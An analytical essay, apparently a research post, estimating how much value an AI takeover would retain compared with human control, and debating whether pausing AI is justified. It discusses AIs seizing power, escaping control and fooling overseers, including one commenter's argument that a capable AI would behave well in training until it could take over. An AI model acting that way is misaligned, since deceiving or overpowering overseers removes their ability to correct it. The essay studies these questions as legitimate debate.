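| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering in worker minds and other sub-processes | −20 | −30 |
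| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Projects that humans would regard as crazy or extreme | −10 | none given |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none given | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | none given | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | none given | −3.2 |
| Ways of making the physical universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
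| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none given | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik expects human empathy to make experiments less cruel. But humans also want many more conscious simulations than a paperclip maximiser would, since finished paperclips are inert, and some of these simulations might be violent games with conscious characters.

The difference between the totals is much too small to mean anything. It is less than half of the 50 points for discoveries nobody can yet imagine, and Tomasik says considerations he left out might dominate all the others. The scores are more useful as a list of things that could go wrong. They show that someone who cares only about preventing suffering can't assume that human control is safer.

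A total utilitarian also has to count happiness, which Tomasik's table leaves out. Suppose the human future contained 1,000 units of happiness, making it worth about 772 overall. If the uncontrolled AI created no happiness, its future would be worth −210, and v would be about −0.27. If it created 300 units, v would be about 0.12. So v could be negative even if the AI caused no more suffering than humans would, provided it created much less happiness. We should expect this if humans would sometimes create good lives on purpose and the AI never would.

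Human control also has dangers. Sotala and Gloor note that people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them raised on factory farms. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with today's flawed values could lock in such practices. Bostrom and Shulman worry that unusually compliant AIs could copy themselves until they form an enormous exploited underclass, and don't think the AIs' consent would reliably protect them.

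Alignment work itself might involve mistreating AIs. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that emulates a human brain, calls the emulation Emma, and tests her for safety. The company repeatedly deceives her into thinking that she has escaped, erases her memories and adjusts her mind whenever she makes the wrong choice. They argue that developers should delay building systems like her until they can resolve the ethical problems, which is a reason for delay that doesn't depend on v.

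The worst outcomes may come from alignment efforts that almost succeed. Tomasik gives the example of designers who want an AI to create huge numbers of simulated human lives. The AI leaves out some detail to save computing power, and the simulated people go mad. A paperclip maximiser would be very unlikely to cause this disaster, because its goal has nothing to do with people. An AI under secure human control would also be less likely to cause it, since its makers could notice the problem and stop it. The danger is greatest in what Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) calls "near misses", where an AI's goals are close to human values and nobody can correct it.

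Near misses complicate the case for delay, because safety research could make takeovers less likely but worse when they happen. Suppose that launching today has a 20% chance of leading to a takeover with v at 0. The future's expected value is then 0.8. If a delay lowers that chance to 15% but turns the remaining failures into near misses with an average v of −0.5, the expected value falls to 0.775, even if no value is lost by waiting.

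The same research effort could instead go toward making failures less terrible. The Foundational Research Institute recommends this "fail-safe" approach, arguing that avoiding very bad outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right. In the example, raising v from −0.5 back to 0 would be worth as much as lowering the chance of takeover by another five percentage points.

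## How good the human-controlled alternative would be

The retained fraction, v, is the value of a future under misaligned AI divided by the value of aligned expansion. Most of the argument so far has been about the numerator. The denominator could fall far short of utopia, because aligned AI would do what some group of humans wanted, and those humans might waste most of the universe's potential value.

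Suppose human control would achieve 10% of the value that is possible and misaligned AI would achieve 1%. Then v is 0.1. Both futures lose most of the possible value, but a takeover still destroys nine tenths of what humans would have achieved. If humans would achieve only 2%, v rises to 0.5, even though misaligned AI would still achieve only 1%.

If both figures fell by half, v and the break-even delay would stay the same. So a low opinion of humanity's prospects weakens the case for delay only if your opinion of the AIs' prospects doesn't fall in proportion.

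### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that we can improve the long-term future by increasing either "Surviving" or "Flourishing". Surviving is the probability that we avoid a future of roughly zero value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. He thinks Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing is below 10%.

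Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, and Flourishing, the value of a future that avoids it, is 10% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10%, which is 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

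MacAskill counts misaligned AI takeover among the futures worth roughly nothing. His comparison would hardly change if a takeover left 1% of the best feasible value, since preventing catastrophe would then add at least 1.8% instead of 2%. In a footnote, he and Fin Moorhouse allow that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if the AIs found the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

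On these numbers, what people do during a pause could matter more than how much safer the pause makes AI. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20%, human control is worth 10%, an AI future is worth 1%, and each year of delay loses 0.1% of the future's value. A delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point is then worthwhile if it lasts no more than about 11 years. A delay that leaves the risk unchanged but raises the value of human control from 10% to 11% is worthwhile for up to 89 years. Nobody has shown that a pause would raise that value, and the extra years could also lower it. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to improve than Surviving.

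### A narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a future without catastrophe could easily lose most of its potential value without anyone noticing, so a figure as low as 10% may be less absurd than it sounds. The paper defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and it measures value by gambles. A future is worth less than half of the best one if a coin toss between the best one and extinction would be preferable to it. Someone who puts human control at 10% should therefore prefer an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of a future worth 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive.

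"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives in and around our solar system. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most of us would be delighted with this future. But to a total utilitarian, it would achieve very little of the possible value, because it leaves nearly every star unused. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of that value.

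Human-controlled futures could also go wrong in ways unrelated to their size, even if the people living in them were content. People might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and lose control of civilisation to whichever kind copied itself fastest. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. They might fill space with blissful minds that had no friends and understood nothing, which would be a disaster unless pleasure is the only thing that matters.

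Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future is like a product of several factors, so one bad factor makes the whole future much less valuable. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

Yudkowsky's argument about fragile value relies on a similar multiplication, but he used it to show what AIs might get wrong. The toy model applies the multiplication to humans as well, which makes v very sensitive to small differences between humans and AIs. If humans averaged 0.5 on each of five independent factors and AIs averaged 0.4, v would be about 0.33. If AIs averaged 0.25, v would be about 0.03, and if they averaged 0.6, it would be about 2.5.

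The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A civilisation that thought carefully about one moral question would probably think carefully about the others. If a single quality set all five factors to the same number, the average future would be worth about 0.17 instead of 0.03, though the target would still be small.

Total utilitarianism is especially demanding because it values each extra galaxy as much as the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that many views that put a ceiling on value are also demanding, though in a different way, so even a common-sense utopia might fall well short of the ceiling. If good and bad things have separate ceilings, a single star system's worth of misery, scattered across a universe of happy people, could cancel half of the achievable value.

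The view that is easiest to satisfy subtracts the bad from the good and then applies a low ceiling to the result. Strangely, it would count a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally bad things and one common-sense utopia as together making a mostly great future. If AIs took over but left humans a few comfortable stars and caused little suffering elsewhere, v could be close to 1 on this view, whereas for a total utilitarian the value of those few stars would be negligible.

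### Whether people would converge or trade

Even if only a narrow range of futures is good, people can reach one if they aim for it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

People already agree on a lot, such as the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people could choose advisers who shared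 their assumptions, as politicians do today, or ignore advice they disliked.

The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are none, the outcome of each person's reflection depends on the values they start with, and there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same values. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences were best, and each could think the other was wasting nearly all of their galaxies.

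This dilemma affects the numerator of v too. If almost any intelligent mind would find the moral truth and act on it, both human control and an AI takeover would go very well, and v would be close to 1. If minds converge only when they start from similar values, human control has an advantage by human standards. So people who are optimistic about human control because they expect almost all minds to converge should be less worried about takeover.

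Forethought considers trade the most likely route to a mostly great future. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much welfare as possible. They could agree that the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other galaxy, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted. This could work even if the minority was small.

Trade works much less well between groups that both want as many resources as possible, as with altruistic AIs and squiggle maximisers. Such groups may become more common as people get richer. People eventually have enough food and housing, but some could go on wanting galaxies as collector's items, or ever more happy copies of themselves. The essay guesses that if 1% of people are altruistic, altruists will make up about 10% of the people whose wants never run out. Those altruists could still disagree about what is good.

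Threats made to extort resources could do more damage than failed trades. On views that weigh bad things heavily, carrying out even a few of them could destroy much of the future's value. Concentrated power would also make trade less useful, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral view.

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of a surviving future was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about trade and convergence moved him close to 10%, and further analysis lowered his estimate to 5–10%. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he summarises the essay by saying that a near-best future is very unlikely by default and that people will have to try really hard to bring it about. The percentages are judgements, and the toy model doesn't independently support them, because its writers chose the number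 of factors.

### What people would do with aligned AI

Barnett had become similarly pessimistic about human control in 2023 after looking at household budgets. He argued that aligning AI with people mostly means making those people richer, because an aligned AI does what its owner wants, and that the best guide to how people would use it is therefore how they spend money now. In American survey data from 2019, voluntary gifts and charity made up about 3.1% of a typical household's spending.

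Barnett expects this pattern to continue, with people sending probes to other stars because they want a return on their investment. Many people who dislike animal suffering eat meat anyway, and he thinks people might well likewise use AIs that could suffer if those AIs were more productive or cheaper to train. He concludes that the moral value of alignment is uncertain and could be negative.

Companies could in principle build benevolent AIs instead of obedient ones, but he doubts that anyone would buy them, for the same reason that few employers would hire a worker who intended to work for all sentient life.

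Several readers agreed with him. One expected power-seeking corporations and governments to have more influence than ordinary consumers, and to be no more altruistic. Another worried less about selfishness than about moral and strategic mistakes. This reader suspected that selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy a million years from now, leaving most resources for moral aims. Barnett replied that people today are far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income.

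Forethought has some evidence for Barnett's view. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only twice the share that Barnett found for ordinary households, despite the enormous difference in wealth. But billionaires can still buy more status and influence, and nobody has observed how people would use the resources of a whole galaxy.

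Another reader objected that the concern had always been that AIs would dominate humans as humans dominate animals, and that arguments about "human values" were a distraction. This objection doesn't help a total utilitarian, who needs to know what humans would do with the power they kept.

Barnett's 2023 argument lowers the denominator of v but has little bearing on the numerator. He allowed that unaligned AIs might have preferences we would find even worse than those of living humans. Even if he is right about people, spending 3% or 6% on the good would still be far more than a squiggle maximiser would spend on it, so v could be close to 0 if by-products are worth little. To show that v is higher, he also needs his 2024 argument about AI preferences and the value of by-products.

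### If a person takes over instead

Human control might also mean control by one person or a small group who used obedient AIs to seize power. Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than this. He makes the comparison in a rough research note for Forethought, published in January 2025 and updated that May.

He argues that evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans whenever these helped them survive and reproduce, and that people still often gain from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers can watch an AI much more closely and try to reward only good behaviour. He concludes that a random future AI might live up to human moral standards better than a random human does.

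But people who would take over the world are more likely than a random human to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some would be vengeful or sadistic, traits Davidson thinks are less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of seizing power to be better than a human at handling threats and other situations where a mistake could be extremely harmful, though a dictator who listened to AI advisers could do equally well.

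An AI takeover also suggests that the AI has bad values, perhaps more strongly than a human seizing power suggests that about the human. Most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, but nobody knows what future AIs will value. If AIs' values vary more than humans' do, the AIs that would seize power could be worse than the humans who would, even if the average AI is kinder than the average human.

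Davidson thinks this effect is only moderate. Whether an AI seizes power depends more on its respect for the law and human authority than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI with admirable goals might take over to achieve them. So a takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent values.

Davidson's comparison relies heavily on future systems resembling the AIs of early 2025, whose developers worked hard to make them helpful and honest. He acknowledges that later systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward getting the work done. This could leave them with drives such as making steady progress or not wasting resources, and an AI with those drives might fill the universe with something worthless.

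Commenters on the forum LessWrong pressed this point in reply to Forethought. One thought Davidson would be right if developers kept training AIs to imitate human text, with a little feedback on behaviour, but expected developers to rely much more on rewarding results. Another argued that a capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns reward and keeps it safe until it can take over. If so, we can learn very little from today's friendly chatbots about which AIs would be kind rulers.

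Commenters also disagreed about how far a dictator's cruelty would reach. One expected the people around the dictator to suffer most, and distant galaxies to be pretty good, because few power-hungry people have strong views about places they will never see. Another answered that an ambitious dictator would send out probes to convert every galaxy into fuel for prolonging their own life. The first view is more hopeful, but it depends on the dictator letting someone else use those galaxies. If the dictator left them unused, a total utilitarian would consider nearly everything wasted, even if nobody was treated cruelly.

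Suppose, for illustration, that broadly shared human control is worth 10% of the best feasible future, a human dictatorship 2% and an AI takeover 1%. If one in five human-controlled futures is a dictatorship, the average value of human-controlled futures falls from 10% to 8.4%, and v rises from 0.1 to about 0.12. If half of them are dictatorships, v is about 0.17.

The effect on safety work could be much larger. Preventing an AI takeover gains nine percentage points of value if broadly shared human control replaces it, but only one if a dictatorship does. A pause that produced perfectly obedient AIs but left them to whoever seized them first might therefore achieve about a ninth of what its supporters hoped. If Davidson's leaning is correct, such a pause would make things worse. Protecting AI systems from theft helps prevent both human coups and AI takeovers, since stolen copies could be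 useful to a human plotting a coup or an AI trying to escape control.

A pause mostly matters in close cases, so averages can mislead. Another commenter pointed out that the relevant comparison is between a world where developers barely solved alignment and one where they barely failed. AIs in the second world are more likely to have kept some human values. MacAskill argues that a civilisation that needed saving from catastrophe was probably badly coordinated or fragile, so its future is likely to be worse than average. Both considerations raise the v that matters for a pause. If the future were worth 8% where alignment barely succeeded and 2% where it barely failed, for instance, v would be 0.25 instead of 0.1.

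### The case for human control

An optimist about human control need only believe that some people in human futures would use resources well and that the others would leave them room to do it, not that most people are good. Forethought's discussion of trade covers groups as small as one person in a million. A misaligned AI with a single goal would have no such group in its civilisation.

Humans also share most of their values with whoever is making the judgement. That matters less to a total utilitarian than to someone who wants the future to be recognisably human, a view that *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* calls "humanity forever". But it still matters to the utilitarian, because many humans care about other minds' welfare and an AI might not.

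The remaining advantage of human control is reflection. Greenblatt argues that people who keep control can use AIs to do a vast amount of research and philosophy, then decide what to do with the universe when they have more options. He prefers this to handing control to AIs with whatever motives training happened to produce. Forethought's doubts apply here too, since people may not want to follow the conclusions of a wiser version of themselves. In the essay's example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers instead, and buy the present anyway.

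Greenblatt prefers human control to AI control, but not because he wants most resources to go to biological humans. He doubts that they would get more than a trivial share in an ideal future, and thinks a trillionth would easily be enough to let everyone alive today live as long as they wanted. He might also be happier to hand the universe to aliens than to AIs. He guesses that aliens would achieve 50% to 90% of the value of human control, and AIs that had taken over only 10% to 30%. He would be fairly happy with dogs in control, too, if someone carefully made them as intelligent as people.

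He reasons that aliens and dogs are in roughly our position, as evolved creatures with values of their own, and he puts less weight on any of his own values that depend on accidents of human evolution. He imagines an AI that is trained on text for the equivalent of 100 million years and then rewarded for results, including for tricking its overseers. This scenario is somewhat worse than what he expects in a typical case. Soares ranks humans, aliens and misaligned AIs in the same order, but expects much larger drops in value between them.

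The person arguing with Greenblatt found this bizarre, because AIs learn from human writing and their developers try to give them good values, while aliens have no connection with us. The critic added that evolution also rewards deception, so aliens might be just as ruthless. Greenblatt answered that he was judging only AIs that had taken over. The critic didn't accept that a takeover was strong evidence of bad values, but estimated that unaligned AI built tomorrow would be 15% as valuable as aligned AI, which is within Greenblatt's range.

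Greenblatt also thinks that an AI takeover probably wouldn't kill everyone, and that the long-run outcome wouldn't be much worse if it did, because the AIs would control the other galaxies either way.

Greenblatt's estimates, combined with one from Forethought, imply that an AI takeover could be as bad for the long-term future as an asteroid that killed all life on Earth. Forethought guessed that after such an asteroid, there would be about a 50% chance of aliens eventually settling our region. On Greenblatt's estimate of what aliens would achieve, that leaves 25% to 45% of the value of human control, before subtracting anything for the aliens' late arrival. An AI takeover leaves 10% to 30%, though both sets of numbers are guesses.

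## The charge that pause advocacy rests on a preference for the human species

It would be hard to accuse Greenblatt of favouring humans, since he might prefer a universe controlled by aliens to one controlled by AIs. But Barnett thinks many people who want to delay AI do favour humans, often without saying so. In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that the usual case for delay sounds utilitarian but rests on a wish to preserve the human species as a category. If he is right, these people can't use Bostrom's enormous numbers to defend a pause, because the numbers come from a theory that gives the species no special weight.

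### The argument step by step

Barnett starts from what he calls the standard case for delay, which he assembled from articles, social media posts and conversations with effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). The first premise is Bostrom's claim that a small cut in existential risk outweighs a long delay. The others are that advanced AI is an existential risk and that slower development would give researchers and regulators time to reduce it. The conclusion is that delay is worthwhile even if people alive today miss decades of medical progress.

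His objection goes as follows:

1. The standard case borrows the astronomical waste argument.
2. That argument applies most directly to catastrophes that destroy all future value, such as an asteroid that ends complex life.
3. An AI takeover would leave a civilisation able to spread through space, even if every human died.
4. An impartial utilitarian has no basic preference about which species runs that civilisation, or whether its members are biological.
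5. So the standard case needs a further premise to explain why a takeover would waste the future, and the premise people usually rely on seems to be a preference for humanity as a category.

Barnett allows that someone could argue for delay on consistently utilitarian grounds, for instance by claiming that AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering, but he complains that advocates of delay rarely make such arguments or give evidence for them. He finds it plausible that AI futures would be about as good as human ones, but his post doesn't depend on this. About v, he claims only that nobody has properly shown it to be low. He also says that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy for the people who died, and denies only that the loss would be astronomical.

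The second step overstates what the standard case requires. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value, someone who wants a ten-year pause needs to believe only that the AI future would be worse than the human one by more than a tiny amount, not that a takeover would destroy nearly everything. How much value a takeover would destroy matters much more if each year of delay loses 0.1%.

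As Barnett says, the standard case needs a further premise, but a modest one is enough. Either a preference for the human species or a good reason to expect less welfare under AI control would supply it.

### Whether anyone had given the evidence

Barnett had seen very few articles by effective altruists that argued for delay on the grounds that AIs would lack consciousness. He suspected that more of them argued that AIs would be conscious, because functionalism is popular in that community. He had also seen few, if any, rigorous attempts to show that AIs would be less utilitarian than humans.

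Carlsmith's report supports Barnett, since it argues very little for the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. But one commenter pointed to Soares's 2022 prediction of a universe full of unconscious squiggles, and said this was also the most common answer in polls below Soares's essay. Shah and Greenblatt had argued with Barnett in 2024 about whether AIs would aim at welfare. So the arguments existed, but mostly as rough estimates and forum comments.

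Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky had already explained what goals to expect. In this commenter's version of the argument, an advanced AI will prefer "paperclipping of some sort" as long as it has coherent preferences and at least one goal it can never get enough of. Barnett asked whether humans fit the same description, and if so, why AI values should be worse. The commenter replied that humans are not coherent and don't necessarily have an insatiable goal, though some might.

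This argument is about how an AI would use resources, and it doesn't settle whether the result would be worth anything. A total utilitarian's goal is insatiable too. Similarly, an engineer in a parable by Soares observes that humans would look single-minded to an AI that wanted only titanium cubes, because they would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations and never spare one for cubes. So v depends on what the insatiable goal is.

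Even if nobody had written the evidence down, that wouldn't show that people were relying on a preference for the human species, because people often leave a premise unstated when they think it is obvious. Most of Barnett's critics in the discussion gave reasons to do with values, consciousness or the danger of acting too soon, though one openly placed significant weight on human civilisation continuing. These commenters may not be representative, and people can find respectable reasons for a preference they would have held anyway.

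### Three kinds of attachment to humanity

Speciesism, in the sense the philosopher Peter Singer popularized, means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The charge is easy to apply too broadly, because someone who seems attached to humanity might care about any of three things. Asking which successors they would accept helps to distinguish the three.

| What the person cares about | Kind aliens as heirs | Cruel humans as heirs | Does the charge apply? |
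|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: that the heirs are human | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| Values: that the heirs care about the right things | Accept | Reject | No |
| Individuals: that people alive now live long and well | No strong view | No strong view | No |

Barnett charges pause advocates with favoring members of the human species, but some of them would accept successors who are not biologically human. A commenter noted that many people who think about the long-term future expect it to contain emulated humans, who would not continue our genetic line. Barnett replied by widening "species" to include faithful digital copies of evolved beings. The charge then still applies to these people, but it is much less clear what it is about, because emulations resemble us in how they think, feel and care about each other, and a utilitarian can have good reasons to want minds like that in control.

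Greenblatt's ranking is harder for Barnett to explain. Greenblatt and Soares both prefer aliens to AIs, but a preference for the human species would give them no reason to, because neither aliens nor AIs are human.

Species membership is also a weak basis for a long pause. Suppose a human future and an AI future would contain equal welfare, and someone counts non-human welfare at half weight. If all the welfare in the human future belonged to humans, v would be 0.5. But if nine tenths of it belonged to digital minds that weren't copies of people, the same discount would apply to them, so the human future would be worth 0.55, the AI future 0.5, and v would be 0.91. To keep v low, this person would have to give full weight to digital minds created under human control and less to identical minds created by AIs, which would no longer be a preference about species.

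### Whose values count

Several critics said that they cared about values. One argued that AIs probably won't care about the same things as people, so a universe that AIs control will be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked whose lights these were, since his own values differ from those of most humans, and the present generation's values differ from those of people not yet born. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether they start to sound parochial.

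Whether the charge holds depends on which values pause advocates want to preserve. It would be parochial for a North American to mourn a future without baseball, but not to fear a future without any concern for suffering, even if they learned that concern in North America. An impartial utilitarian can likewise treat human values as evidence of what humans would do with power, without thinking that the values matter because they are human.

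Yudkowsky and Soares take a position of this kind in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They care about minds quite unlike ours but don't expect AIs to share that concern, a view Soares also expressed in an earlier essay on cosmopolitan values. They would find it dystopian to lock civilisation into the values of 21st-century humans, and think humanity should build superintelligence someday. They oppose rushing because an intolerant mind with a head start could prevent any other civilisation from arising in its part of the universe. They might even welcome a few minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, as long as nobody gives them absolute power.

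They may be wrong about what a superintelligence would do, and in their answer they mostly refer readers elsewhere for the evidence. But if they are wrong, their mistake is about AI, and the charge of species preference doesn't fit them.

One critic objected that Barnett also draws a line, only slightly further out, because he excludes rocks and plants from moral concern. Barnett agreed that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view, and he doesn't believe in objective moral facts. But he answered that utilitarians have traditionally drawn the line at sentience or preferences, because a being without either has no welfare to promote, and that species is not relevant in the same way. This is a fair answer in an argument about what utilitarianism implies, but it gives people who aren't utilitarians no reason to change their minds. Barnett accepts that, and says his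 argument is compatible with someone holding a different moral theory.

The critic then asked whether a thermostat or a plant that grows towards the light has preferences. Barnett expects economic pressure to make AIs person-like, with preferences much more complex than a thermostat's. He also pointed out that many arguments for AI risk assume that AIs will have preferences, at least in the sense of acting on goals. If AIs had no preferences, there would be less reason both to fear them and to value them.

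But a system could be dangerous merely because it steered reliably towards some outcome, whether or not it felt anything. Fearing a takeover therefore requires believing that the AIs would have goals, but not that they would have welfare. Having goals would imply having welfare only if satisfying any goal were good for whoever has it, which the critic didn't accept.

### People alive now

Barnett describes his own ethics as a mixture of concern for himself, his family, his friends and other living people, and an impartial utilitarian concern for everyone else. This gives him reason to fear an AI takeover, which might kill the people he loves, but also reason to want AI soon, because it might cure ageing before they die of it. He has estimated how many deaths a ten-year pause would cause. He thinks that speed is the better personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about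 15%, and that delay becomes reasonable when the risk is very high, such as above 50%. He reached a similar position earlier in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where only one of three moral perspectives clearly favoured a significant delay, and he found that one uncompelling.

People alive now may also want humanity to continue after their deaths. One commenter cited the film *Children of Men*, in which humans become infertile, to illustrate how depressing it would be to have no successors. The commenter didn't think this preference was speciesist, just as it isn't speciesist for a couple to want a baby instead of a robot. A robot that is never built loses nothing, because it never exists.

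Another commenter objected that this doesn't settle which future is better. If somebody will exist in either case, we still have to ask whether the humans or the AIs would have more of their preferences frustrated. The first commenter replied that people could also choose to have no descendants of any kind.

Barnett doubted that the preference for humanity's survival is very strong. He argued that if people cared that much about future generations, they would save far more of their income for them. The commenter replied that one person's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives, so people can spend their money on themselves and still care a great deal. This seems right, and a vote on whether to give up a few years of life for humanity's survival would be a better test. But a utilitarian would count the result as the preference of eight billion people, which might justify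 some delay but not the millions of years that Bostrom's calculation can support.

Barnett offers a different test. In one scenario, everybody alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens colonise the world. In the other, everybody gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of biological humans replaces them. He expects most people to prefer the first scenario, even though humanity goes extinct in it. He concludes that they care much less about the species than about other things.

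Most people would probably prefer the first scenario, but it also includes 98 more years of life, much better years and a gentler death. A cleaner test would keep all of these the same and vary only the heirs.

The example also shows how far ordinary moral judgement is from total utilitarianism. An extra 98 years for eight billion people is almost 800 billion years of life. A supercluster of 10²³ people, Bostrom's lower figure, would together live that many years in about a quarter of a millisecond. A total utilitarian should therefore give the utopia almost no weight and ask whether the aliens or the new humans would make better use of the stars. People who choose the utopia without asking this aren't putting their species first, but they aren't maximising total welfare either.

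### Replacement by the next generation

Barnett also compares an AI takeover to the way every generation dies and leaves the world to people who didn't exist when it was young. He coins the word "shumanity" for all the humans alive today. Shumanity and its particular values will eventually disappear with or without AI. He doubts that replacement by AIs would be much worse than replacement by future humans, since in both cases everyone now alive is gone and somebody else continues civilisation. He adds that mass extinctions have happened repeatedly without ending complex life.

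A critic answered that shared genes and culture pass on much of what people care about. The critic argued that it would be terrible if the next generation suddenly cared about almost nothing we value, but that this is very unlikely with human children and quite likely with AIs. Barnett replied that future AIs won't be arbitrary minds either, because human data and training methods will shape them. That makes AIs less different from human children, but it is unclear how much of what people value would survive the training, as Christiano's dispute with Soares shows.

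The critic also thought that people have obligations to their successors, based on contracts, inheritance and the benefits they received from earlier generations. On this view, the present generation has no right to give away its successors' influence. This is a non-utilitarian reason for delay, so Barnett could take it as support for his diagnosis. But it depends more on commitments to particular heirs than on their species, and it could extend to AIs that humans had raised and made promises to. The critic thought these obligations were much weaker towards people in the very distant future, so they cannot replace Bostrom's argument for protecting the next billion years.

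The comparison with generations works best for the kind of future Barnett expects. He thinks unaligned AIs will probably seek legal rights, take jobs and acquire property within existing institutions, and he would let them have some control of the future, just as he would human children who didn't share his exact values. Such a gradual transition might resemble a change of generation. But v is about AIs that seize power, and those would be much less like a new generation.

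For a total utilitarian, the comparison shows that replacing one group with another isn't a loss in itself, but not that every replacement is equally good. Past mass extinctions provide little evidence about whether AIs would have welfare or create good lives for others, because the survivors were living things related to the species that died out.

### What follows from not knowing v

Barnett replies to many of these objections by arguing that our ignorance is symmetric. An AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than a human one, and he thinks we have little information either way. He recommends suspending judgement instead of treating human control as the default.

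Ben Millwood had disputed this symmetry in February 2024, in an exchange with Barnett in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts. Millwood said that we more or less know that humans are conscious and have values with the potential to be good, while we don't yet know either about AIs. Barnett called it a "weird asymmetry" to trust humans for their potential but not do the same for AIs. He said we have plenty of evidence about humans, much of it about factory farming, slavery, war and genocide. Millwood expected that factory farming would end and that humans would eventually do enough good to outweigh the harm they had done. He feared that an unaligned AI might seize power for some trivial purpose and take no interest in moral philosophy.

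Knowing more about humans isn't in itself a reason to favour them, since some of what we know is terrible. A better reason is that some people already aim to do good, while perhaps no AI would.

If only the AI future is uncertain, the formula makes v the average of that future's possible values, measured against the value of the human future. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI civilisation would have no welfare. For v to be 1, the other possibilities must average twice the value of the human future. If the chance is 80%, they must average five times its value. This doubt has to be about whether these AIs in particular have welfare, not whether digital minds in general do. Someone who claims to know nothing about AI values isn't entitled to expect that AIs would create vast numbers of very happy minds and humans wouldn't, because that is a definite prediction.

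When a commenter argued that even a small reduction in risk has enormous expected value, Barnett replied that the same reasoning could support acceleration. He also objected to letting a "knife's edge" difference, such as 51% against 49%, decide policy. He warned that this would lead to paralysis, with people constantly changing strategy in response to fragile analysis.

The formula is this sensitive. If an AI future has a 51% chance of being worthless and a 49% chance of being twice as good as the human one, v is 0.98. A one-percentage-point cut in risk then justifies a delay of 200,000 years if r is a billionth, or about ten weeks if r is 0.1%. If the two probabilities are swapped, v is 1.02 and no delay is justified. Barnett is right that nobody should switch between these policies because a guess has moved by two percentage points. But setting v to 1 is no more neutral than choosing another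 value. It also differs from suspending judgement, because without an estimate of v the formula gives no answer for or against delay.

It may then be better to wait and learn more. *Unpicking Extinction* shares some of Barnett's doubts. It finds the badness of human extinction less self-evident than people might assume, and holds that what we leave behind matters. It still concludes that we should delay extinction by default, because extinction is irreversible and delay keeps more options open. When another reader raised option value, Barnett replied that large changes are generally hard to reverse, and that the same rule would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution. The reader thought that caution might have been right at the time, even though things turned out well. The two cases also differ because people could still regulate factories after building them, but could not regulate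 AIs once they had lost control to them.

Barnett has another reason for doubting that safety work matters so much in the long run. Greenblatt had told him that accelerating AI by a year would increase the available cosmic resources by only one part in ten billion, so its indirect effects must matter more. Another participant, Pablo, suggested that the first generation to build AI as capable as humans would have far more influence than the millionth generation over how much artificial sentience exists in a trillion years. Barnett replied that such influence might "wash out". An asteroid would prevent anyone from settling space, but alignment research might only change the values of whoever settles it, and those values could change again many times.

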